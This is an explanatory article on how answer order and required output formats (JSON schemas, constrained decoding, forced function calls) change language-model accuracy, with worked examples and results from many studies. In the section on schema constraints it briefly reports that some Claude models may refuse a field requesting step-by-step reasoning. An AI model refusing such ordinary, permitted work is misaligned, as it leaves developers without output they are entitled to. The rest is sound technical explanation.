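# How required output formats and answering before explaining change what language models answer

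## How a model writes an answer, and what a format or order instruction changes

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it produces a reply piece by piece, and whoever sends the question can include instructions about the form of the reply. Some instructions set the order, such as answering at once, explaining first, or answering and then explaining. Others set the format, such as a single letter, a line that begins "Answer:", or JSON, a notation of named fields that other software can read. Developers mostly add these instructions for convenience, because a program can extract a figure more easily from a labelled field than from three paragraphs of prose.

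A required format should not change the content of an answer. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) defines the format tax as a model's performance with a free-form reply minus its performance when it must use a format. For many models, this tax is not zero. Such results are hard to interpret because a format can also change the order of the reply. If the first field is the answer, the model must answer before it explains, so a fall in accuracy could come from the format or from the order. Separating the two effects requires some knowledge of how a model produces text.

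### One token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several; a number such as 460 may be one token or more, depending on the model. To choose the next token, the model runs the text so far (the instructions, the question and whatever it has already written) through its layers once. This run is a forward pass. It ends in a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a standard formula, which *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) uses as its starting point, turns the scores into probabilities:

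```
p(v | earlier tokens) = exp(score of v) / sum of exp(score of w) over all tokens w
```

The software then picks the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and starts the next forward pass. A 200-token reply takes 200 of these choices.

Each probability depends only on the text before it, because the later text does not exist yet. The model also does not revise text it has already written. If it opens with "450" and two sentences later writes that an overtime rate applies, it can add a correction, but a program that reads the answer field still receives 450. An explanation written after an answer therefore cannot affect that answer, but the request for an explanation can, because it is in the prompt and so comes before the answer.

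### Three orders for one problem

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, illustrate their study with a word problem about a worker called Eliza. She earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours of a week and 1.2 times that rate afterwards, and this week she worked 45 hours. She earns $400 for the first 40 hours and $60 for the other five, at $12 an hour, for a total of $460.

In an answer-only reply, the model writes "460" and stops, because the prompt asks for no explanation. In an answer-first reply, it writes "460" and then the working. In a reasoning-first reply, it writes the working and then "460". Researchers usually call prompting for this last kind of reply chain-of-thought prompting.

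The answer-first and reasoning-first replies can contain exactly the same sentences, but the model reaches the total differently. When it reasons first, it writes that 40 hours at $10 make $400 and that the overtime comes to $60. Both results are then part of the text it reads, so it only has to add them. When it answers first, it has to produce the first digit of the total from the question alone, in a forward pass that goes through the same fixed number of layers however many steps the problem has. Two easy mistakes are $450, which ignores the overtime rate, and $540, which pays it for all 45 hours. The explanation that follows depends on whichever figure the model states.

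The same choice arises inside JSON. Here is the problem with the "reasoning" field first:

```
{
  "reasoning": "40 hours at $10 make $400. 5 hours at $12 make $60.",
  "answer": 460
}
```

And with the "answer" field first:

```
{
  "answer": 460,
  "reasoning": "40 hours at $10 make $400. 5 hours at $12 make $60."
}
```

JSON attaches no meaning to the order of fields, so a program that reads either of these gets the same fields and contents. But the model writes the reasoning before the answer in the first (reasoning-first) and after it in the second (answer-first).

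Many current models complicate this with hidden thinking, which is reasoning generated before the visible reply. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, the company's Claude models work through a problem before replying and use that work in the final answer. Developers get at most a summary of it, never the raw text. OpenAI also hides its models' reasoning tokens. As the programmer Armin Ronacher pointed out in August 2026, the hidden reasoning is ordinary text that the model writes into a scratchpad before its final answer. In the format of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, markers separate an analysis section from a final section, and software sends the analysis elsewhere.

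If a model has done Eliza's arithmetic in hidden thinking, the "answer" field can come first in its reply and still be based on written working. Experimenters cannot always turn hidden thinking off. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 reject requests to disable it, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects a reasoning effort of "none". Claude models can also skip thinking when a request looks simple, so in a single test a model may use hidden thinking on the hard questions but not the easy ones.

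### Ways to impose a format

The least restrictive method is two-pass generation. The developer first asks the question without mentioning a format, then makes a second call asking the model to convert its reply. The format has little chance to affect the answer, which already exists by the second call. The conversion can still introduce errors, which Tam and colleagues occasionally saw with the small model Llama 3 8B. The developer also pays for two calls.

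A format request is made entirely in the prompt, for example by asking for JSON with a "reason" field and an "answer" field. The prompt may include a schema, which lists the fields a reply must contain, their types and sometimes their order. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that a prompt only changes the probabilities of tokens, so the model can still write a reply that doesn't follow the format. How often this happens depends on the model's training. In OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), the older model gpt-4-0613 scored below 40% on a test of following complex schemas, while a newer GPT-4o model that OpenAI had trained to follow such schemas scored 93%.

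That was still too unreliable for software that breaks on a missing bracket, and OpenAI got to 100% by adding constrained decoding. This method leaves the prompt alone and acts on the choice of token. Before each choice, software works out which tokens could legally continue the text under the required format. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1 again:

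```
p_masked(v) = p(v) / (sum of p(w) over all allowed tokens w)    if v is allowed
p_masked(v) = 0                                                 if v is not allowed
```

Suppose a model has read Eliza's problem and is about to write its first token. It gives "Let" a probability of 0.60, "4" a probability of 0.25 and "5" a probability of 0.15. The format requires a bare number, so only digits are allowed and the probability of "Let" becomes zero. The probabilities of the two digits add up to 0.40, and dividing each by that total gives 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 for "4" and 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375 for "5".

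The odds between the two digits are still five to three. But the mask has removed the model's most likely reply, which might have started "Let me work out the regular pay" and reached a total some sentences later. A model that would probably have reasoned first now has to answer immediately, and the chance of an opening "5", as in the mistaken $540, has risen from 15% to 37.5%.

The mask also does not depend on what is likely to follow each allowed token. A "4" could begin "460" or "40 hours at $10 make $400". If only a fifth of the replies beginning with "4" would have continued as bare numbers, but all of those beginning with "5" would have, then valid replies beginning with "4" have a total probability of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, compared with 0.15 for those beginning with "5". Sampling only from the valid replies the model would have written unaided would therefore produce "4" 25% of the time,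 but the mask produces it 62.5% of the time. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves that the two distributions can differ in this way. Removing the difference exactly would require computing the total probability of all valid continuations after each token, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as generally impractical.

JSON mode, an option that several companies offer, guarantees valid JSON but no particular fields. A developer still has to ask for JSON in the prompt. Otherwise, according to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the model may produce whitespace until it hits the length limit. The model also determines the order of the fields, and it can put the answer before the reasoning even when the prompt lists the reasoning first.

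Constrained decoding with a schema closes that gap. OpenAI converts the schema into a grammar and recomputes the allowed tokens after every token. If the schema has a single numeric field called "value", an opening brace is allowed at the start of the reply but not after the model has written `{"val`. The model writes the fields in the order the schema lists them, so whoever drafts the schema also decides, perhaps without noticing, whether the model reasons before it answers. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, however, Claude writes all required fields before any optional ones, so a developer who lists "reasoning" first but marks only "answer" as required will get the answer first. A field that asks for step-by-step reasoning may also lead some Claude models to refuse, and Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

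In practice, a schema constraint nearly always comes with a format request. Anthropic automatically adds a prompt that describes the expected format. Lee and colleagues considered testing a constraint with no format information in the prompt but dropped the idea because the output was incoherent. To measure the effect of the mask itself, an experimenter has to keep the prompt fixed and turn only the mask on or off. The constraint guarantees only the form of the reply, so the sum in the "answer" field can still be wrong.

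Forced function calling is the strictest of the five. A function call is a reply that names a piece of the developer's software and supplies its inputs, usually as JSON. By default the model decides whether to make a call, but a developer can require a call to one specific function. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a strict mode that also applies the schema constraint to the inputs. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a forced call comes with no hidden thinking and no explanation before it, even if the prompt asks for an explanation. If the function takes a single input called "answer", Eliza's problem becomes answer-only. Anthropic says that, based on its testing, forcing a call should not reduce performance, but it gives no figures. Several of its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, do not accept forced calls.

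### Comparing two conditions question by question

To find out whether order or format matters, researchers put the same questions to the same model under two conditions. Suppose they ask 100 questions, once reasoning-first and once answer-first, and get these counts:

| | Answer-first right | Answer-first wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Reasoning-first right** | 70 | 20 |
| **Reasoning-first wrong** | 4 | 6 |

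Accuracy is 90% when the model reasons first (70 + 20) and 74% when it answers first (70 + 4). The drop is 16 percentage points. This is easily confused with the relative drop, which is about 18% because the model loses 16 of its 90 correct answers.

The table also shows 24 flips, questions the model gets right under one condition and wrong under the other. Accuracy alone can hide them. Had 12 questions gone each way, both conditions would have scored 82%, and the order would have seemed to make no difference even though about a quarter of the results had changed. Some flips are noise, since a model that draws its tokens at random may answer the same prompt differently on two runs, and these flips are equally likely in either direction.

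McNemar's test builds on this. It sets aside the 76 questions with the same result under both conditions and asks how lopsided the remaining 24 are. If order had no effect on accuracy, each flip would be as likely to favour one order as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact version of the test adds up the chances of getting 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 heads in 24 tosses and doubles the sum, so as to count equally lopsided results in the other direction:

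```
p = 2 × (1 + 24 + 276 + 2,024 + 10,626) / 2^24
  = 25,902 / 16,777,216
  ≈ 0.0015
```

A split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would occur by chance in about one in 650 such experiments. With 12 flips in each direction, p would be 1.

Lee and colleagues apply McNemar's test to free-form and structured replies to the same questions. Their "flip rate" is the share of questions a model gets right in free form that it gets wrong in the required format. For the table above, with reasoning-first as the baseline, it would be 20 out of 90, or 22%. This is a narrower measure than the count of 24 because it leaves out the four questions that changed from wrong to right.

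## What happens to accuracy when the answer comes before the explanation

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced chain-of-thought prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which also included an early test of order. They placed eight solved examples before each maths problem. In the standard prompt, each example gave a question and then its answer. The chain-of-thought prompt added a few sentences of working between the two. The models imitated the format of the examples. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, adding the working raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 17.9% to 56.9%.

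The worked examples may have raised accuracy simply by helping the model draw on relevant knowledge from its training. To test this, Wei and colleagues moved the working in each example to after the answer. The model still read the working, but it now had to answer the new problem before writing any of its own. If reading worked examples were enough, the gain should have remained.

The gain vanished. These are the scores, in percent, for LaMDA 137B, another Google model of the time:

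| Task | Answer-only | Answer-first | Reasoning-first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K word problems | 6.5 | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| SVAMP word problems | 29.5 | 30.7 | 36.7 |
| MAWPS word problems | 43.2 | 43.6 | 57.9 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 59.5 | 63.0 | 85.8 |
| Is the coin still heads up after these flips? | 49.0 | 50.2 | 99.6 |
| Join the last letters of two words | 5.8 | 0.0 | 77.5 |

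On GSM8K, the gap between 6.1% and 6.5% is no larger than the variation Wei and colleagues got by reshuffling the examples. This counts against the idea that the prompt merely activates knowledge, because the model benefited only when it wrote the working before the answer. A narrower version of the idea remains possible, since working through a specific problem could help a model retrieve relevant facts as well as supply intermediate results. Extra text alone did not help, as the model scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots before its answer in place of the working.

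### When the reply opens with "yes" or "no"

Wei and colleagues imposed the order of answer and explanation through their examples. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that chat models often answered first without being told to. When asked yes/no questions, GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT 98.40% of the time.

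The questions came in three sets of 500, which Zhang and colleagues designed to need more steps than one forward pass allows:

- Is this number prime? The numbers were all primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer was always yes.
- Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? The answer was always no.
- Given a list of 12 one-way flights, can a traveller get from one city to another? The answer was again always no.

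The models did badly, and adding "Let's think step by step" to the question removed most of the errors. The table gives error rates in percent:

| Question set | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, step by step | GPT-4 | GPT-4, step by step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Primes | 67.8 | 0.4 | 74.8 | 7.4 |
| Senators | 30.6 | 0.0 | 87.0 | 0.0 |
| Flights | 82.0 | 27.8 | 88.4 | 4.2 |
| Average | 60.1 | 9.4 | 83.4 | 3.9 |

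Whenever a model answered wrongly, it went on to justify the answer. GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685. In a new session, Zhang and colleagues asked each model about such claims from its own explanations, for example whether 9677 is divisible by 13. Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67.37% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87.03%.

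Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing. The model gives a wrong answer, then supports it with false statements that it can identify as false when they are presented separately. Reasoning first does not eliminate the problem, because an early mistake in the working can have the same effect. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 still made 58 errors on the prime and flight questions, and it identified the false claim in 55 of them.

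The error rates are harder to interpret because every question in a set had the same correct answer. A model that habitually answered "No" to questions about primes would get the whole set wrong, however much it knew about numbers. GPT-4's 74.8% error rate on primes is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests such a habit. The experiment also compared the step-by-step prompt with a plain question, rather than with an explicit instruction to answer first.

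### The answer can change while accuracy stays put

Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, started from a mistake that many models were making at the time, the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Xie asked a model each multiple-choice question twice, once requesting the option before the logic and once requesting the logic first. The consistency score was the share of questions on which the model chose the same option both times.

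Across four models and four test sets, consistency ranged from 65.8% to 90.2%. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest consistency, on 1,000 questions from LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. Its accuracy was 60.4% when it answered first and 62.2% when it reasoned first, yet it gave a different answer to about 340 of the questions. Some of these changes were probably noise, and others may have been from one wrong option to another. The consistency score does not separate these from changes caused by the order.

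Which order was more accurate depended on the test and the model. On MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, reasoning first raised scores by 2.2 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5.5 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 5.7 for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with answering first. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, answering first gave higher scores for Claude (by 0.8 points), GPT-4o mini (2.3) and Llama (3.4), while Gemini scored 1.6 points higher when it reasoned first.

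Claude's replies to two TruthfulQA questions show that either order can produce a wrong answer. When Claude answered first, it said that Nigeria had not won a Nobel Prize, then mentioned the Nigerian writer Wole Soyinka's prize and explained that it belonged to an individual. When it reasoned first, it mentioned Soyinka before answering and chose "yes", the correct option. But when asked when to watch out for vampires, Claude correctly said that vampires aren't real when it answered first. When it reasoned first, it also began by saying so, but then compared vampire legends and concluded that the time to watch out was at night. Xie attributes this error to overthinking.

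Xie also proposes consistency as an easily measured indicator of reliability, because more consistent models tended to be more accurate. The correlation between consistency and accuracy on the unmodified question was above 0.9 on three of the four test sets and 0.65 on the fourth. Each correlation is based on only four models.

### Walking to the car wash

In a question that spread from a post on Mastodon, someone wants to get a car washed at a place 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The person has to drive, because the car needs to be at the car wash, but all four chatbots in the original post said to walk. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the independent researcher Heejin Jo found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered a version of the question correctly without a system prompt. With a short prompt that made it go through the situation, task,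 action and result, it answered correctly in 17 of 20 trials.

Jo had come across the question while testing InterviewMate, a system that coaches people during job interviews. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) put the same four steps inside that system's real prompt of more than 60 lines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 20 trials with the short prompt, and then in all of another 100. With the long prompt, it was right in none of 20 trials when the prompt described one job candidate and in 6 of 20 when it described another.

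Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics" for making the model state a conclusion before going through the steps. One reply fits that explanation very well. The model opened with "Short answer: Walk", which would have misled anyone who read only the opening. It then worked through the four steps, found that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

But that reply came from a single manual test, and the two prompts differ in much more than order. The long one includes instructions to answer in 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps, and to play a job candidate. Its full line about specifics, "Lead with specifics, not generalities", is a call for concrete detail and only arguably for putting the conclusion first. Jo's explanation also doesn't easily account for the gap between 0 and 6 correct answers, because only the candidate's details changed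 between those two conditions. The study shows that a reasoning procedure that works in a short prompt can fail in a long one. Testing the effect of order would require the same long prompt with only the order reversed.

Apart from the order of answer and explanation, the short distance mentioned in the question also pushes models towards the wrong answer, "Walk". *The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how strongly seven models favoured "Walk" over "Drive", and six of them favoured "Walk" under all six phrasings of the problem. Removing or contradicting the short distance moved every model towards "Drive". Changes to the goal of washing the car had smaller effects, in no consistent direction. Writing down the purpose of the trip before answering may help a model avoid this error.

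Few studies directly test the order of answer and explanation in models with hidden thinking. Jo's trials ran without it because setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, switched off Sonnet 4.6's extended thinking. Hidden thinking should make an instruction to put the conclusion first less harmful. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) examines prompting and thinking separately. It gives eight models questions from the US law school admission test under three prompts, including one that demands step-by-step elimination and one that demands only a letter. The letter-only prompt asks for no explanation, so the study does not test an answer followed by one.

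### Where answering first does as well or better

The clearest text-based results in favour of answering first come from a task in which the explanation consists of quotations. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to label documents and quote the passages that supported the label. One task was to decide whether a research abstract supports or contradicts a claim, and another was to spot personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. They sampled 300 items from each of five datasets and asked for JSON in both orders. The table gives label accuracy in percent:

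| Dataset | GPT-4, answer-first | GPT-4, reasoning-first | Gemini, answer-first | Gemini, reasoning-first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 89.7 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 87.0 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| WikiAttack (personal attacks) | 79.0 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 69.0 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 87.0 | 88.8 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 83.5 | 78.3 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

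GPT-4 labelled four of the five datasets better when it gave its answer before its explanation, and Elbakian and Carton report significant differences on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC. They found no significant differences for Gemini.

Evidence Inference may not be a real exception. When GPT-4 had to quote first, it produced no valid quotation for 40% of the documents in that dataset. The published counts show that its 88.8% accuracy leaves out these failures and is based on 159 correct labels out of 179. HealthFC has the same problem to a smaller degree, so on these two datasets the two orders may have been scored on different questions.

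Quoting a passage involves no calculation, which may be why quoting before answering brought no general benefit. It can also steer the model towards the wrong material. GPT-4 made 50 labelling errors on SciFact when it quoted first. In 30 of them, it had found the evidence that human annotators marked, and it gave the right label when the prompt pointed that evidence out. Elbakian and Carton attribute these 30 errors to confounding passages that the model had also quoted.

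Something similar may happen with pictures. Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026), in *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, showed vision-language models (models that take images as well as text) pictures from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Each came with one true statement and two false but plausible ones. A picture of a traditional khanjar dagger, for instance, came with statements calling it a ceremonial sword or a hunting knife. The model judged each statement separately, and the main measure was how often it accepted a false statement about a picture after getting the true one right:

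```
rate = (share with true statement right - share with all three right)
       / share with true statement right
```

Models often accepted more false statements when they reasoned first, especially in Arabic and its dialects, and generally accepted fewer when they answered first and then gave evidence. Accepting fewer false statements does not always mean better visual perception, because a model that rejects most statements will also accept few false ones. This rate therefore has to be read alongside accuracy on the true statements.

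Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, kept the instructions and JSON format fixed and changed only the order of the answer and explanation. In one task, models had to say whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. The paper reports F1 for the contradictions, which combines the share of contradictions a model finds with the share of its "contradiction" labels that are right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 79.2 when the explanation came first and 52.1 when the answer came first. LLaVA-1.5-7B did better with the answer first, scoring 75.6 compared with 62.4 when the explanation came first.

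A large change in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the model reasoned better or worse. In another task, Qwen had to pick which of two pictures matched a caption. If the match was the first picture, Qwen was right 71.5% of the time when it reasoned first and 42.5% when it answered first. If the match was the second picture, it was right 55.5% of the time when it reasoned first and 82.5% when it answered first. Averaged over both cases, accuracy was almost the same, at 63.5% and 62.5%. The order mostly changed which picture Qwen tended to choose, and had little effect on how well it matched captions to pictures.

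Some of the drop in accuracy from reasoning first in these tests may also come from missing answers rather than wrong ones. Liang and colleagues found that reasoning-first replies more often broke the expected format, for example by wrapping the JSON in a code block or refusing all the options, so simple software failed to extract an answer.

Training can also make answering first the more accurate order. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) reports that training a model to write a rationale before predicting a disease from a patient's record made its predictions worse. Performance recovered when the training examples put the label before the same rationale. The proposed reason is that whatever wrote the training rationales already had the diagnosis, whereas at test time the model has to justify a conclusion it has not yet reached.

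Liang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They also trained models on rationales written with the correct label visible, and after training, both models scored 1 to 5 points higher on each of the three labels when they answered first. Before training, Qwen had scored 27 points higher on contradictions when it reasoned first, but after training it scored 1 point lower that way.

### Reasoning first compared with not explaining at all

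PRISM-Bench is a set of 1,027 visual puzzles from Chinese civil service examinations. Qian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *PRISM-Bench*, used it for two tasks. In one, a model solves the puzzle. In the other, it reads a worked solution containing one planted error and names the first wrong step. They tested five open models both reasoning-first and answer-only, so the results measure the value of writing out reasoning at all, and say nothing directly about an explanation that follows the answer. Accuracy is in percent:

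| Model | Finding the error, answer-only | Finding the error, reasoning-first | Solving, answer-only | Solving, reasoning-first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5-VL-7B | 56.8 | 36.1 | 27.0 | 26.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-VL-9B | 58.6 | 55.4 | 36.3 | 32.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 50.1 | 57.4 | 21.2 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.2-11B-Vision | 20.2 | 34.4 | 23.4 | 24.1 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 18.3 | 39.7 | 25.2 | 24.6 |

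Asking the models to reason first changed their accuracy at finding the error by between -20.7 and +21.4 points, depending on the model. Repeated runs of the same test typically differed by less than 1.5 points, so noise cannot explain the largest changes. The changes in accuracy at solving the puzzles were much smaller, and three of the five were under one point.

In Qian and colleagues' table, two of the three models that gained from reasoning first, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking and MiMo-VL-7B-RL, are trained to reason. This fits poorly with their suggestion that writing out reasoning helps models without such training by letting them work through the problem. The reasoning-first replies also sometimes hit the length limit before reaching an answer, which could explain part of the losses.

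*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) found a more uniform loss of accuracy in image classification. Average accuracy was highest when the prompt asked for no explanation and fell as the requested explanation became more complex. Llama 4 Scout was an exception on textures, which it classified correctly 76.4% of the time without an explanation and 86.1% of the time when it had to give one in the form of logical axioms.

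### Which tasks gain

Wei and colleagues found that writing out the working before answering helped much more on multi-step arithmetic problems than on one-step ones. PaLM 540B scored 94.1% on one-step problems with or without the working, but on a set of multi-step problems the working raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. PaLM had little room to improve on the one-step problems, but LaMDA 137B had plenty and still gained only 3 points on them, from 73.2% to 76.2%. On the multi-step problems, it rose from 7.6% to 44.9%. These comparisons are with replies that gave only an answer. In the same paper's control test on maths problems, such replies scored about the same as those that gave the answer before the explanation.

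Reasoning first therefore helps most when the answer depends on intermediate results that the model can work out one at a time, as in multi-step arithmetic, coin flips or a search through a list of flights. It probably also helps when a question has an unstated condition that is easy to miss, though the car wash question is only one example.

Reasoning before answering improves accuracy little or not at all when the model can recall or recognise the answer directly. In tests by Liang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 86.2% on easy questions about pictures when it reasoned first and 87.8% when it answered first. Reasoning can also lower accuracy on commonsense questions, as in the 2022 experiments, where GPT-3's score on one set fell from 79.5% to 73.5% when it wrote out its reasoning.

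Answering first is most likely to help when the reasoning is likely to bring in misleading material, such as irrelevant quotations or a plausible story about a picture. The evidence for this is weaker, because most of the measured advantages are a few points and come from older or fairly small models. The kind of task alone also doesn't predict the result for a particular model. Results for Qwen and LLaVA moved in opposite directions on the same contradictions.

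## Why asking for an explanation afterwards can change the answer

An answer-first prompt, unlike an answer-only prompt, asks for an explanation, and the model reads that request before it answers. In Eliza's problem, adding "then explain your reasoning" can change how likely the model is to begin with "4" rather than "5", even if it never writes the explanation.

Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, turn this into a prompting method. They start from the observation that chain-of-thought prompting changes two things at once. It adds an instruction, such as "think step by step", and it puts reasoning tokens in front of the answer. Write x for the question, d for the instruction, c for the reasoning and y for the answer, which they treat as a single token for simplicity:

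```
Reasoning-first:  c ~ LM( · | x, d_think )     then  y ~ LM( · | x, d_think, c )
Answer-first:     y ~ LM( · | x, d_explain )   then  c ~ LM( · | x, d_explain, y )
```

LM( · | ...) means the model's probabilities for what comes next, given the text after the bar, and "~" means a draw from them. In the first line, the answer depends on both the instruction and the reasoning, while in the second it depends only on the instruction. In the second case, software can therefore stop the model as soon as it has stated its answer, which avoids generating the explanation but keeps any effect the instruction had on the answer.

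### The gains in 117 comparisons

Sin and colleagues tested ten open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three proprietary models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini). With hidden thinking turned off, they ran each model on nine tests, both answer-only and answer-first, for 117 comparisons. Five of the tests use competition mathematics from the three levels of the American AMC contests and two rounds of the Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT). The others are GSM8K, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, the multi-subject MMLU-Pro and the logic and language puzzles of BIG-Bench Hard.

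According to the published score tables, accuracy was higher when the answer came first in 99 of the 117 comparisons (84.62%), unchanged in two and lower in 16. The mean relative gain was 15.57%. The paper's abstract gives somewhat higher figures, 87.18% and 16.30%.

Relative gains look large when the starting score is low. Llama 3.1 8B gained 100% on the February HMMT problems by going from 1.44% to 2.88%. Llama 3.3 70B made a more substantial improvement on AMC 8, from 19.78% to 28.73%, which is 45% in relative terms and 9 points in absolute terms. Across all 117 comparisons, the average gain was 2.1 points:

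| Test | Comparisons improved | Mean relative gain | Mean gain in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AMC (three levels) | 37 of 39 | 25.0% | 3.0 |
| HMMT (two rounds) | 22 of 26 | 23.1% | 1.0 |
| GPQA | 11 of 13 | 10.1% | 4.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 of 13 | 4.5% | 1.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 11 of 13 | 3.2% | 1.8 |
| GSM8K | 8 of 13 | 1.1% | 0.2 |

On GSM8K, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.7 points for Ministral 3 14B to a gain of 2.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. Nine of the ten open models got fewer than 35% of the problems right in the answer-only condition. This is hard to reconcile with Sin and colleagues' suggestion that models already answer such short problems well without help, which leaves little room for improvement.

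A split of 99 to 16 is too lopsided to be noise, even though the comparisons share models and questions and so are not independent. Something in the answer-first prompt helped, but it is less clear that the request for an explanation was the cause.

### The prompts differed in other ways

The equations contain no instruction for the answer-only condition, but the experiment used a strict one. For GSM8K, the answer-only prompt described the model as "a direct math expert" that must output only the number, with no reasoning or explanation. The answer-first prompt described it as "a post-reasoning math expert". The study therefore compares a request for an explanation with a ban on one, and some of the difference could come from the ban making answers worse. A third prompt that asked for the answer without mentioning explanations would have separated the two effects.

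The GPQA prompts differ more, because only the answer-first version includes the instruction "Think hard without outputting any explanation". GPQA also shows the largest average gain in points, and two models account for half of it. Qwen3.5 9B's score rose from 43.60% to 58.65%, and Qwen3.5 27B's rose from 49.89% to 62.70%. On MMLU-Pro, where neither prompt includes an instruction to think hard, the same two models' scores changed by less than a point.

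For the AMC and HMMT problems, the answer-only prompt asked for a bare integer, while the answer-first prompt asked for "Answer:" and then the number, so the format changed as well as the instruction. The prompts for GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard used the "Answer:" label in both conditions and did not include the phrase "think hard". The average gain on those three was 1.2 points, which is probably the fairest estimate of the effect, though the ban on explanations still applies there.

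Answer-first scores would also rise if models sometimes reasoned before giving their answer. GSM8K allows a rough check because reasoning helps so much on it. Qwen3.5 4B scored 19.33% answer-only, 19.48% answer-first and 95.83% when it could use hidden thinking. If one answer-first reply in 20 had included reasoning before the answer, the score should have been nearly 4 points higher than the answer-only score. It was only 0.15 points higher, so such replies must have been rare on that test. On GPQA, the scores can't rule out early reasoning, because it could explain the rise of 13 to 15 points in two models.

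The difference in token limits probably explains little of the improvement. The open models could write up to 2,048 tokens in the answer-only condition and 4,096 in the answer-first one, but in both conditions the answer comes at the start of the reply, long before either limit. The proprietary models had the same limit of 8,192 tokens in both conditions and still improved in 24 of 27 comparisons.

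### Asking for a summary or a confidence level instead

If any request for more text had the same effect, the content of the explanation would be beside the point. Sin and colleagues tested this by asking for a one-sentence summary or a confidence level after the answer, in place of a justification. They publish average scores for the three versions but leave out the answer-only baseline. Their justification averages match those of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral Small 24B in the main results, so the baseline for those models can be filled in (accuracy in percent):

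| Test | Answer-only | Answer, then summary | Answer, then confidence | Answer, then justification |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA | 33.71 | 32.59 | 34.53 | 35.88 |
| MMLU-Pro | 41.61 | 43.54 | 44.40 | 45.26 |
| GSM8K | 20.77 | 20.24 | 21.05 | 21.76 |

Asking for a justification gave the best results on all three tests. Sin and colleagues conclude that having to justify an answer encourages the model to reason coherently internally before it answers. On MMLU-Pro, however, asking for a summary produced more than half of the gain, which suggests a more generic cause, such as lifting the ban on further text. On GPQA and GSM8K, asking for a summary did slightly worse than asking for nothing, as their account predicts. The confidence prompt is also not a clean control, because it asks the model to "briefly explain why", and on GPQA, only the justification prompt includes "think hard".

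The versions differ by 0.7 to 3.3 points, averaged over three models. These differences fit the idea that the type of explanation matters, but they don't show what happens inside a model when it answers a prompt that also requires a justification.

### Learning only from the text after the answer

The same idea can be built into training. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts a model to make every token of an example reply more probable. Sin and colleagues leave the answer out of this calculation (they "mask" it) and train only on the n tokens of the explanation that follows:

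```
loss = - sum over i = 1 ... n of  log P( c_i | x, y, c_1, ..., c_(i-1) )
```

The training data were about 3,500 maths problems with integer answers. Each model was given the problems with their correct answers and wrote its own explanations. In a test on Mistral Small, training on the model's own explanations led to a GPQA score of 45.17%, compared with 36.40% for training on a stronger model's explanations.

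Training a model to explain its answers afterwards can change the answers, because the same weights produce both. When the model writes an explanation, it uses what it computed while reading the question, so training that improves the explanations also changes how the model processes questions.

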